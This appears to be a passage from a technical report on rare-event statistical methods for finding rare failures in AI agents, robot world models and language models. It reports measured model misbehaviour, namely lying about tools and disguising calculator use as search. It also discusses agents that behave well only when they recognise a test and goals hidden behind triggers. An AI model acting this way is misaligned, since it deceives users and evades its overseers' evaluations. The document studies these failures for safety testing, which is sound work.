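The model's noise also combines real chance with uncertainty from the model's limited information. Suppose a certain fruit is so slippery that a robot always drops it. A model that can't detect this from the image might show a drop in only 30% of runs. The tester would then mistake an inevitable drop for a chance one.

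Steering the noise directly can also make the weights very uneven because generating a video uses so many random numbers. The same problem occurs in long runs. Splitting avoids it because it never changes the noise distribution.

### Why the search finds the model's errors

A search for failures run inside a world model cannot distinguish a real danger from a mistake in the model. Suppose real failures occur with probability 10⁻⁷, and the model reproduces them all but also generates false failures with probability 10⁻⁵. The failure probability in the model is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Even an estimator with no sampling error would therefore give a result about 100 times too high, and on average 100 of every 101 failures it produced would be false.

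If the model instead simulates every real failure as a success, the same perfect estimator returns a failure probability of zero. Even after a thorough search, the tester has no sign that anything is wrong.

Ordinary tests of a world model can easily miss small errors that matter for rare events. Suppose the model's probability for every event is within 0.001 of the real value. A robot that really succeeds 70% of the time would appear to succeed between 69.9% and 70.1% of the time. But an event with a real probability of 10⁻⁷ could have any probability in the model from zero to about 0.001, which is 10,000 times the real value. By the rule of three, showing that the model and reality disagree in fewer than one in ten million runs would take about 30 million paired runs without a disagreement.

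The errors are also likely to be worst in the situations the search targets. A world model learns mostly from common events, so it has few examples of the situations just before a rare failure.

A tester can replay the model's failures in reality and keep only those that happen again. When only one in 101 is real, this takes thousands of replays, as with a judge's false flags. Replaying removes failures that occur only in the model, but it doesn't recover real failures that the model wrongly predicts as successes.

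### Successes that never happened

Most of the evidence on the direction of these errors comes from robots that handle objects. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading world models against recordings of real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Each model received the first image and the exact movements that followed, then had to predict the rest of the recording. In one fruit-picking example, the real gripper closed on nothing, but the model showed it holding the fruit.

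The recordings last about two minutes and contain many attempts, about 40% of them failures. After each attempt, another AI model checked whether the predicted scene matched facts about the real one, such as whether the gripper was holding a cup. On the robot with the most closely matched training data, the best model scored 73 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 60 over whole recordings. The other four models tested on that robot scored 33 to 42 over whole recordings. All five had trained on recordings in which about a fifth of the attempts were failed or poor.

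The models predicted the robot's arm much better than the objects it touched. Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89 for arm position and 45 for object position. A tester can therefore get a video that follows the commanded movements closely but shows the wrong result.

The models can also wrongly predict failure. In another of Duan and colleagues' examples, the robot closed every drawer, but the model predicted that one would stay open. The scores combine both kinds of error, so they don't measure how often models wrongly predict success.

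In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured that rate more directly. They took successful robot demonstrations, altered the movements, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran the altered movements to check whether they failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released world model predicted success for 79% of 484 sequences that had failed. Given one failed and one successful sequence, it rated the successful one higher about half the time, which is no better than chance.

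*MiraBench* (2026) suggests a cause. In one test, the instruction described the robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model produced a convincing video of the robot lifting it. The model had learned mainly from successful attempts, so it generated the usual outcome.

Training on failures helps. When Xu and colleagues added their altered sequences to the training data, the share of failures predicted to succeed fell to 30%, and the model rated the successful sequence higher about 74% of the time. But it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% after the same amount of training without the altered sequences. On a different set of tasks, the model predicted failure nearly every time, regardless of the actual outcome, so a tester who looked only at the failures would have thought it excellent.

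### Small changes and wrong targets

World models also tend to understate how much a small change in a scene can affect a robot's success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points in a conventional simulator. They then ran the same policies inside seven world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the difference was smaller in the world model.

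In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A search that follows such a model gets little guidance where the policy starts to fail, and might move away from the failure.

The most relevant result for wrong goals concerns the type of failure. Zhang and colleagues distinguish execution failures, such as dropping the right object, from planning failures, such as going for the wrong one. On average, the world models misjudged how often each type occurred by 16 to 34 percentage points, while repeat runs of the conventional simulator differed by only 6. In one case, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference run, but in the world model it tried to pick up the basket. A tester might mistake that for a wrong goal when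 the actual problem was a poor grip.

The policy reacts to the images the model generates, so a small error in an image can send the arm toward a different object. This doesn't happen in Duan and colleagues' test, where the movements are fixed in advance.

The Google DeepMind team found a more encouraging case with its own world model, built on the video generator Veo. The team edited camera images to add unfamiliar objects, then ran robot policies in the world model from the edited scenes. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, one policy headed for a banana, an object it knew. Many of its failures with new objects were of this kind. Moving competently toward the wrong object looks much more like pursuing a wrong goal than dropping a cloth does.

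This sort of failure may be easier to simulate than a slipping grip, because the wrong choice is visible before the robot touches anything. The team also found potentially unsafe behaviour in edited scenes and then reproduced examples with real robots, which is the right order for a failure search. But these failures were common enough to find by watching ordinary runs, so the results don't show how well the model would represent a failure that happens once in a million runs.

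### Good rankings and poor failure rates

Developers mostly judge these models by whether they rank policies correctly, and several models do this well. The Google DeepMind team ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight policies and found that success rates in the world model correlated strongly with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions.

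Correlation doesn't measure the accuracy of a failure rate. If a model's success rates were exactly five percentage points too low for every policy, the correlation would be perfect, but a policy that never fails would appear to fail once in 20 runs. The number of trials also limits these comparisons. Even if a policy had succeeded in all 90 real sessions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

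The direction of the error varies between models, so there is no standard correction. The Veo model's success rates were too low. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model's success rates were too high, especially for policies that seldom succeeded. A line fitted to the baseline's results gives a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails. The paper's own model had an average error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. That accuracy is useful for choosing between mediocre policies but far too coarse for estimating the rate of failures rarer than one in a hundred.

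Reka's *WorldModelGym* points out that all these uses assume that runs in the model have the same distribution as real ones, an assumption that developers rarely test directly. No published comparison has checked a world model at failure rates close to those that call for importance sampling or splitting.

### OpenAI's check against real use

The best-documented comparison of simulated and real failure rates comes from language models. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, described earlier, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations from an older model's deployment. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, comparing the forecast rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate after release.

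OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The log-scale correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier is high partly because the rates vary so widely. For GPT-5.4 alone, they ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a twofold error in one category has little effect on the correlation.

Two of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied:

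| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation's forecast of the rate was 21 times too low, and assuming no change from the previous model would have been closer. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than that assumption. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most to a developer.

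To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. Flaws in that environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers think the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

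Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a command depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model produce the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave that model the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

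A separate model then tried to pick the real session from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would give. This is impressive, but it measures typical sessions. An unrealistic response in one session per 100,000 would barely change the score, yet a search for rare failures could keep returning to it.

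A simulator whose tools work too reliably could also hide an AI's failures. The researchers note that unexpected tool faults often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulated network that never went down would leave out some of the most important situations.

Deployment simulation uses plain sampling, so it can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling. This could make rarer failures measurable, but it wouldn't remove errors in the simulated environment.

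Simulating only one new reply is another drawback when the search is for wrong goals. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in the paper's experiments, but those measured known kinds of misbehaviour in chat. A fault like the one in Monster Gridworld appears only after the agent's own actions have changed its situation.

### When the situation looks like a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Rare-event methods can make it more likely, because a situation built to provoke failure often looks staged.

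Steering doesn't cause a bias if it only changes how often the tester picks each real conversation. A real conversation that looks like a test will also look like one after deployment, so the model's behaviour in it should count towards the failure probability, and the importance weight makes it count in the right proportion. The bias appears when the search edits or invents situations, or when the simulator leaves signs that real use doesn't have.

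Suppose an agent misuses its permissions in 1% of a certain kind of situation, but never when it recognises a test. If something in the simulator lets the agent recognise the test in 90% of those runs, the estimated failure rate will be ten times too low. If the agent recognises the test in every run, the tester will see no failures.

Williams and colleagues measured how often this might happen with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's private reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight:

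| Source of the conversations | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |

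Scheming here means secretly working against the developers' intentions, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The copies of GPT-5.2 recognised almost every traditional test as a test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Simulated deployments looked about as natural as real use.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. The coding problems were recognisable every time, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while working on them. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the low figures for written reasoning don't prove that its behaviour was unaffected.

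A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the estimated rate of most failures too low or too high, but it could hide a wrong goal completely. "Behave as intended when this looks like a test" is a possible proxy goal, and if training situations look like tests, it leads to the same behaviour in training as the intended goal. The two goals would then lead to different behaviour only in situations that look real, which a search through staged situations would never reach.

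The simulated deployments looked natural because they began with real, unedited conversations. A tester who steers the search by choosing among such conversations keeps the situations natural, but can find only those that users have already produced. Rewriting the conversations can produce new situations but may make them look artificial. The tester can check for this by asking a copy of the model which situations, ordinary and steered, look like tests. If it labels 5% of the ordinary ones as tests and 60% of the steered ones, a low failure rate in the steered set is weak evidence of good behaviour.

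The tester could also penalise the search for situations that the copy labels as tests. But the search may then learn to produce situations that the copy fails to label as tests and that still look staged to the agent, just as a search inside a world model learns to exploit the model's mistakes. The tester would have to check the results with a second detector that the search did not use.

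## Failure regions that the search misses

Suppose a run fails if a standard normal variable Z is above 5 or below −4.5. The upper region has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the lower one about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about the upper region draws from a normal distribution centred on 5, as in the earlier example. With 10,000 draws, nearly every experiment gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and a calculated relative error of 2.4%. The true probability is about 13 times the estimate, a difference of about 500 calculated standard errors.

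The estimator is still unbiased. About one draw in 10²¹ falls below −4.5, and such a draw has an average weight of about 3 × 10¹⁵. About one in 10¹⁷ experiments with 10,000 draws would include such a draw, and its probability estimate would be about 3 × 10¹¹. Nobody will ever see these impossibly large estimates, but they bring the average over all experiments up to the right answer.

Steering the search makes it miss the larger region. Plain sampling reaches that region about once in 300,000 draws, so a million draws would have a 97% chance of finding it. Moving the proposal to 5 makes it practically unreachable. The adversary that learned to push a pendulum over on only one side failed in the same way.

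### Dominating points

Steering sampling toward the most likely failure can make estimates very unreliable. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) gave examples in which the estimate's variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling, grows as failures get rarer, or is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

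One example is a random walk whose steps average 0.5. The walk fails if its average step is at least 1.5 or at most -1.5, so upward failures are much more likely than downward ones. Tilting the steps toward 1.5 makes upward failures common. But the estimate's variance grows without limit as the walk gets longer, because of downward failures that the tilted walk almost never produces. Sampling the two directions separately and adding the estimates fixes this.

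The dominating points mentioned earlier show how many proposals a problem needs. For standard normal inputs, take a failure point **a** and draw a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line from the origin. A failure **x** lies beyond this boundary if

**a** · (**x** − **a**) ≥ 0.

A dominating set is a minimal collection of such points for which every failure lies beyond at least one of the boundaries. In the two-region example, the dominating points are 5 and −4.5.

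A proposal centred on **a** gives a draw **x** the weight e^(|**a**|²/2 − **a**·**x**). Beyond the boundary, the weight is at most e^(−|**a**|²/2), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the point at 5. In the opposite direction, the weight has no upper limit. A mixture with a component at every dominating point therefore keeps the weights of all failures small, but some failures may have large weights if the proposal omits a point.

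*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the data can fail to reveal that a failure region was missed. Its theorem defines a failure as Z ≥ γ or Z ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and centres the proposal on γ. The two-region example has γ = 5 and k = 0.9. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only as a power of γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone. The relative error calculated from the sample also grows no faster than a power of γ, except with a probability below 2⁻ⁿ for n draws. The tester would therefore conclude that the method was working well.

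They saw the same thing in an experiment with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy proposal with two normal components did well, but choosing it required some idea of how many regions to expect.

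### How splitting loses the larger region

Splitting uses no importance weights that could become extremely large, but it can discard the runs that lead to a failure region before any of them reach it. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives several examples of this. In the best-known example, a run depends on two standard normal variables, A and B, and fails if A > 4 or B > 5. The first kind of failure accounts for 99% of the total probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

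The score starts at 0.85 for an average run and falls to 0 at failure. As B increases, the score drops quickly at first and then levels off. As A increases, it hardly changes until A reaches 3.5, then drops steeply. The table shows which runs reach each level and how many of them, in the correct proportions, are there because of A:

| Score at or below | Reached through A | Reached through B | Share reached through A |
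|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A ≥ 3.7 | B ≥ 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | A ≥ 3.8 | B ≥ 3 | 5% |
| 0.1 | A ≥ 3.9 | B ≥ 4 | 60% |
| 0 (failure) | A ≥ 4 | B ≥ 5 | 99% |

With 500 runs per level, an average of only two or three should have a high A at the first of these levels. Often none do, and every copy the search makes from then on has a high B. Small moves seldom take a copy from one region to the other, so the search usually ends with the minor kind of failure.

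*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* repeated this experiment 10,000 times. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but most individual estimates were far too low, and the typical error was a factor of about 78. The few searches that found the larger region overestimated its probability enough to offset the low estimates in the average. A tester who runs the search once will probably get a low estimate. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) used the same example to test a method that builds a quick approximation to the score, and most of its runs also began with too low a failure probability.

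The failures are easy to find with a better score. If the score were the smaller of 4 − A and 5 − B, the same runs would fail, but most runs reaching each later level would have a high A. Breitung argues more generally that many scores describe the same set of failures, that the answer can depend on which one the tester picks, and that the tester can't tell from the output whether the choice was bad.

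Missing a failure region doesn't always make the estimate of the total failure probability wrong. Breitung also tried an example with four equally important failure regions, and only 9 of 50 searches found them all. In a larger experiment on a similar example in *Directional subset simulation*, standard subset simulation's estimates weren't too low on average, although Breitung had expected underestimates. When the regions are alike, the surviving runs indicate fairly well how likely the lost ones were to fail. But the list of failures is still incomplete, which could matter more than the total if one of the missing kinds comes from a wrong goal.

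### When a missed region is harmless

As the earlier example with failures above 5 or below −6 showed, a missed region can make the variance enormous and barely affect the estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* therefore proposes asking how close the estimate is likely to be with a moderate number of draws. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the main and minor parts of the failure region, V the relative variance for the main part alone, and r the chance that a draw lands in the minor part. With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error of n draws is at most

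√(V/(n(ε − nr))) + p₂/p,

provided that nr is below ε. With 10,000 draws, ε = 5% and the lower region at −6, the bound is about 11%. With the lower region at −4.5, the second term alone is 0.92 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it allows even an estimate of zero.

The paper's experiments support the argument. In a rerun of Glasserman and Wang's random walk with 10,000 samples, ignoring the downward failures made almost no difference. These failures accounted for 0.8% of the total for a 10-step walk and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it for a 100-step walk.

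A second test measured how often random noise in an image's 784 pixels makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there were probably many more. A proposal using only the most likely point gave nearly the same estimates as proposals using up to 41. The estimates also agreed with plain sampling where it was feasible.

Failures outside the first point's boundary made up about 20% of the total, but they were close enough that nearly 1% of the draws landed among them, or about 90 of 10,000. Omitting a dominating point is much less serious if the proposal still samples the failures near it. However, the calculated errors were too small. At three of the four noise levels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% to 89% of the time.

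The theory applies when the tester has found the most likely failures. For the digit classifier, an optimization program first used the network's weights to find the most likely failing input. The tester in the two-region example had found the less likely side and had no way to know it. Even when the tester finds the more likely side, the estimate may be too low. The paper gives an example equivalent to failures above 4 or below −4.04, where a proposal centred on 4 gives an estimate 46% too low practically every time. That error may be acceptable to someone who needs only the order of magnitude.

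Missing a small failure region is less acceptable when a tester is looking for wrong goals than when estimating the total failure probability. If 99% of an agent's failures come from clumsiness and 1% from a wrong goal, a search can miss every failure of the second kind and still estimate the total to within 1%. Counting only competent failures removes the clumsy ones from the total, so the tester can't overlook the wrong goal in this way. But if the agent has several wrong goals, the search can still miss one that causes only a small share of the competent failures.

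### What the remedies can do

The first example is easy if the tester knows about both regions. The tester can take half the draws from a normal distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4.5, which gives a 10% error with about 940 draws. But it is hard to know whether the list of regions is complete.

*Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Dieker and Lam, 2023) shows that even a complete list may not be enough when there are many variables. Suppose a failure occurs only when ten independent standard normal variables all exceed 1, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸. The most likely failure has every variable equal to 1. A proposal centred there produces a failure only once in 1,024 draws, because each variable is below 1 half the time. Estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes about 800,000 draws. This is far fewer than the 10 billion that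 plain sampling would need, but a tester who stopped after 500 might wrongly conclude that the region was empty.

#### Treating unexplored situations as failures

Arief and colleagues don't need a complete list because they estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They rely on the earlier assumption that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure, which they call orthogonal monotonicity. In the simplest version, all failures have positive values for every variable. A safe run then guarantees that every situation in the box between that run and the origin is also safe, because if one of them failed, the more extreme run would have failed too.

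The boxes around all the safe runs together cover a region that must contain no failures. Everything outside that region counts as a possible failure, so it forms an outer approximation that contains the whole failure region, including parts the search never visited.

In the two-region example, the tester could apply the method to each side. If the most extreme safe runs were at 4.8 and −4.2, the tester would count everything beyond those points as a failure. This would give an upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability, about four times the true value. The bound is loose, but it includes the failures in the lower region that the search missed.

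With more variables, the boxes leave a jagged boundary with far too many dominating points. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then adjust its threshold until every situation it labels safe lies inside one of the boxes. The network has a simpler boundary, so an optimization program can find its dominating points and build a mixture proposal. In a simulated car-following test, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

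The upper bound assumes that the tester knows the input distribution, which must be normal in the version Arief and colleagues analyse, and that the optimization program finds every dominating point of the learned region. It also assumes monotonicity, which is the most doubtful assumption for wrong goals. For the mouse that seeks the corner, a safe run with distant cheese could lead the method to count closer positions as safe even where the mouse ignores the cheese. If monotonicity fails, the upper bound can be too low. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a new way to describe the situations so that monotonicity holds, but a tester would need to know a lot about the failures to check that the new description had worked.

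#### Keeping searches apart

Another remedy is to start searches in different places and prevent the most successful one from displacing the others. *Directional subset simulation* divides the situations into bins by their direction from the average situation. Each bin has its own thresholds, so runs that improve quickly in one bin don't eliminate runs in another.

This worked well on Breitung's example if the bins kept the two failure regions apart:

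| Bins | Typical error, 500 runs per level | Typical error, 4,000 runs per level |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard subset simulation) | 78-fold | 5.1-fold |
| Two bins, mostly one region in each | 3.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Two bins, with the larger region and half of the smaller one together | 76-fold | 5.6-fold |

Badly placed bins gave no benefit. The paper suggests that engineers often know enough about a structure's likely failures to place the bins well. Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is a bin for each combination of high and low values, but twenty variables would need about a million. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes another modification for searches that get stuck in one region.

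Repeating the same search is less reliable. If nine in ten searches end in the same minor region, three independent searches will all end there about 73% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The searches need to differ in something that affects where they end, such as the score they use or the features they can change.

#### Reserving some draws for plain sampling

The earlier safeguard of taking half the draws from the reference distribution is called a defensive mixture, and the share taken from that distribution, α, can be varied. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) shows that no weight can then exceed 1/α. With α = 10%, the maximum weight is 10, whereas the first example had weights of 10¹⁵.

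The cap doesn't make the missing region much easier to find. Out of 10,000 draws, 1,000 come from the reference distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.5 is about 0.3%. Finding one such failure would take an average of 2.9 million total draws, ten times as many as with plain sampling. If one appeared among the first 10,000, it would have a weight of about 10 and push the estimate to 0.001, roughly 270 times the true value.

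Estimating the total to within 10% would take about 250 million draws, compared with 27 million for plain sampling. The variance is finite and the sample variance will eventually become reliable, but only after the tester has taken more draws than plain sampling would have needed.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives a bound for learned proposals with the same trade-off. One term depends on how inaccurate the learned proposal is and grows as the defensive share shrinks, while another grows with the share. Defensive draws therefore work best as a safeguard for a proposal that is already good. The rule of three applies to these draws, so they can also be used to put an upper bound on what the steering missed.

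### A wrong goal that nobody has thought of

Every remedy except plain sampling depends on knowing something about the failures. For a learned goal, that knowledge usually comes from guessing the proxy goal, such as "go right" or "collect keys". If nobody has guessed the goal, the search has no importance function designed for it.

Suppose a CoinRun tester suspects that the agent goes right wherever the coin is, and has changed the level generator to misplace the coin half the time. As calculated earlier, the tester can then use 400 runs to estimate the rate of failures with a misplaced coin as 4 × 10⁻⁶, to within 10%. But suppose the agent has also learned to ignore the coin when the level has a particular background, which appears once in 20,000 levels. The true failure probability is then about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is more than 13 times too low.

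The search has a better chance of finding the unexpected failures here than in the first example. Moving the coin doesn't affect the background, so these failures are as common in the steered runs as in ordinary ones. The 400 runs have about a 2% chance of including one, which would have a weight of about 2 and be easy to notice. A search that steered many features toward a suspected failure could easily make the unusual background less likely. Testers who steer only the features they have a reason to change keep some chance of finding failures they didn't expect.

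A regret-seeking adversary does not have to guess the agent's goal, and it could find the background that triggers the failure if it can edit the background. But if only one exact background triggers the failure, all the others have the same effect on the agent's regret, so regret cannot guide the search toward the right one.

#### Triggers and the limit of black-box search

A learned goal may switch on only when a specific trigger appears, such as a date or a combination of features. Without the trigger, the agent can behave exactly like one with the intended goal. Splitting then cannot rank runs by how close they are to failure, and a failure predictor has no failures to learn from.

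*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* calls a system a black box if the tester can choose its inputs and observe its outputs but doesn't understand what happens in between. Some black-box methods use a numerical measure of performance, while others, as *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) notes, use only whether a failure occurred. If a trigger has no effect until it is fully present, every method has only whether a failure occurred to work with.

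A short calculation shows why steering can't help. Divide the reference distribution into M equally likely kinds of situation, and suppose that the agent fails in exactly one of them. The tester has no reason to suspect any kind more than another. If a proposal draws kind i with probability gᵢ, its chance of hitting the trigger, averaged over all the places the trigger could be, is

(g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_M)/M = 1/M.

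The probabilities gᵢ must add up to 1, so the answer is the same for every proposal, including the reference distribution. Any proposal that is better for some triggers is worse for others.

Learning from earlier runs doesn't change this, because a run that misses the trigger looks exactly like a run of a sound agent. Until an adaptive search hits the trigger, it learns only which kinds of situation it has already ruled out. With a million kinds, avoiding repeats reduces the average search from a million runs to about 500,000. No black-box method can do better on average without a further assumption.

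A trigger is much harder to find when partly matching it has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a trigger requires 20 yes-or-no features to have particular values, so that about one situation in a million contains it. If the agent's behaviour changed slightly with each correct feature, a tester could switch the features one at a time and find the trigger in about 20 runs. If the behaviour changes only when all 20 are correct, trying the combinations takes about 500,000 runs on average, even though the failure probability is the same in both cases.

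An assumption about where triggers tend to be can restore the advantage. A tester might suspect that dates are more likely to matter than wall colours, and spend 90% of the runs on a group containing 1% of the situations. This finds triggers in that group about 90 times faster than plain sampling, and triggers anywhere else about ten times more slowly. Earlier versions of the agent could also provide a useful assumption if their goals switched on in a wider range of situations. But if a search based on such an assumption finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that there are no triggers outside the suspected group.

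#### What access to the network might add

The calculation above applies only to the agent's visible behaviour. A tester who can inspect the inside of the network may find a partial signal even when the behaviour gives none.

The agent's action probabilities, suggested earlier as a score for splitting, are the easiest to use. If part of a trigger raises the probability of ignoring the coin from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, no practical number of runs would reveal the difference, but the tester could read it directly from the network's output. The scores a deterministic agent gives to actions it doesn't choose may provide a similar signal.

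Internal activations could provide an earlier warning. A network that responds to 20 features together has to combine information about them somewhere. One part of it might respond more strongly as the number of correct features increases, even though the action stays the same until all 20 are present. The tester could search for levels that increase this response, but would first have to find that part among thousands or millions of others, probably without an example of the trigger.

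Methods that extrapolate from activations may fail here too. If the part of the network that detects the trigger uses ReLU units, its output can be exactly zero in every ordinary situation. A distribution fitted to those zeros contains no information about how often the output becomes positive. The tester would have to examine an earlier point in the network, where the separate features still cause some variation.

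Analyzing the weights can reveal failures that no test has produced, as the integer program described earlier does for small networks. But even complete access to the weights doesn't guarantee that the tester can find a trigger. A network could compare a scrambled version of its input with a stored value, much as a computer checks a password without storing it in readable form. The tester might find the check but have no practical way to work out which input would pass it. Someone could deliberately insert a trigger this way. Ordinary training seems less likely to produce such a check, because it works by small improvements and a check that responds to only one exact input offers few of them. For the same reason, a wrong goal that arises by accident may be more likely to leave the partial signals that rare-event methods need.

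## Checking and reporting an estimate

Suppose a developer claims that an agent fails once in ten million runs. Confirming this to within 10% by plain sampling would take about a billion runs, which is why the developer used a rare-event method. Anyone deciding whether to accept the claim must therefore check it indirectly, by testing the method on problems with known answers and looking for signs that the estimate is unstable or incomplete.

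### Agreement with plain sampling

The easiest check is to compare the method with plain sampling on a more common version of the event. The tester can make the event more common by using a weaker agent, relaxing the failure threshold or raising the share of distinguishing levels. Parulekar and Liu tuned their splitting method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can measure, before applying it to tokens as rare as 10⁻⁹.

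The plain-sampling estimates are noisy too. In the comparison by Angell and colleagues, a request with one failure in 10,000 plain samples has an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Two importance-sampling estimates could differ by a factor of 200 and both fall within that interval.

The comparison also left out requests with no observed failures, which distorts it. If each request has a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵, only about one in ten will produce a failure in 10,000 samples, and the plain estimate for that one will be at least 10⁻⁴. A perfectly accurate importance-sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low.

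The comparison should include what the failures look like as well as how many there are. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) compared splitting with direct simulation of a system that occasionally jumps from one stable state to another. As jumps became rarer, their average duration followed a quite different trend with one of the importance functions than in direct simulation. For an agent, a tester could compare the coin's position or the length of the run.

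Agreement at 10⁻³ doesn't guarantee accuracy at 10⁻⁷, because a different kind of failure may dominate there. Comparisons at several probabilities are more convincing, since they show whether the error grows as the event gets rarer.

### Recovering a planted failure

A tester can check the method on rarer events by planting a failure. For example, they could alter a copy of the agent to ignore the coin when three unrelated features of a level coincide, and use the level generator to calculate how often that happens, say once in ten million levels. The person running the search shouldn't know the trigger, or they could choose an importance function to suit it.

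The token events in Yang and colleagues' work serve a similar purpose, because Yang and colleagues could independently calculate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. But they specified which token the search should look for, so the test was easier than finding an unknown failure.

Recovering one planted failure is weak evidence that a search works. Even if the search recovers 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to failures like the planted ones. A failure planted with a few lines of code outside the network leaves no trace in the network's activations, so testing a search that uses activations requires a failure trained into the network itself.

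### Agreement between different searches

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a form of splitting that sorts unfinished replies into groups, often by the model's internal activations. The method copies replies in sparse groups and removes some from crowded groups, adjusting the replies' weights to compensate. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped. Estimates from two different groupings should therefore agree if the samples are large enough, and a clear disagreement means at least one sample is too small.

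*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) compares three importance functions on the same problem and shows how large the samples may have to be. The confidence intervals from the three functions eventually overlap, but this takes more runs as the event gets rarer. In one case they still did not overlap after six million runs, and the paper takes this to mean that the computation should continue.

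When two estimates disagree, the higher one is usually more believable, because missing a kind of failure lowers an estimate. The main exception is an estimate that depends on one enormous weight. With importance sampling, the tester can investigate by calculating the weights that failures found with one proposal would have under the other. In the earlier example with failures above 5 or below −4.5, a failure at −4.6 has a weight of about 10¹⁵ under the proposal centred on 5, while no failure above 5 has a weight greater than 4 × 10⁻⁶. A single failure below −4.5 from the second search would therefore show that the first had missed a kind of failure.

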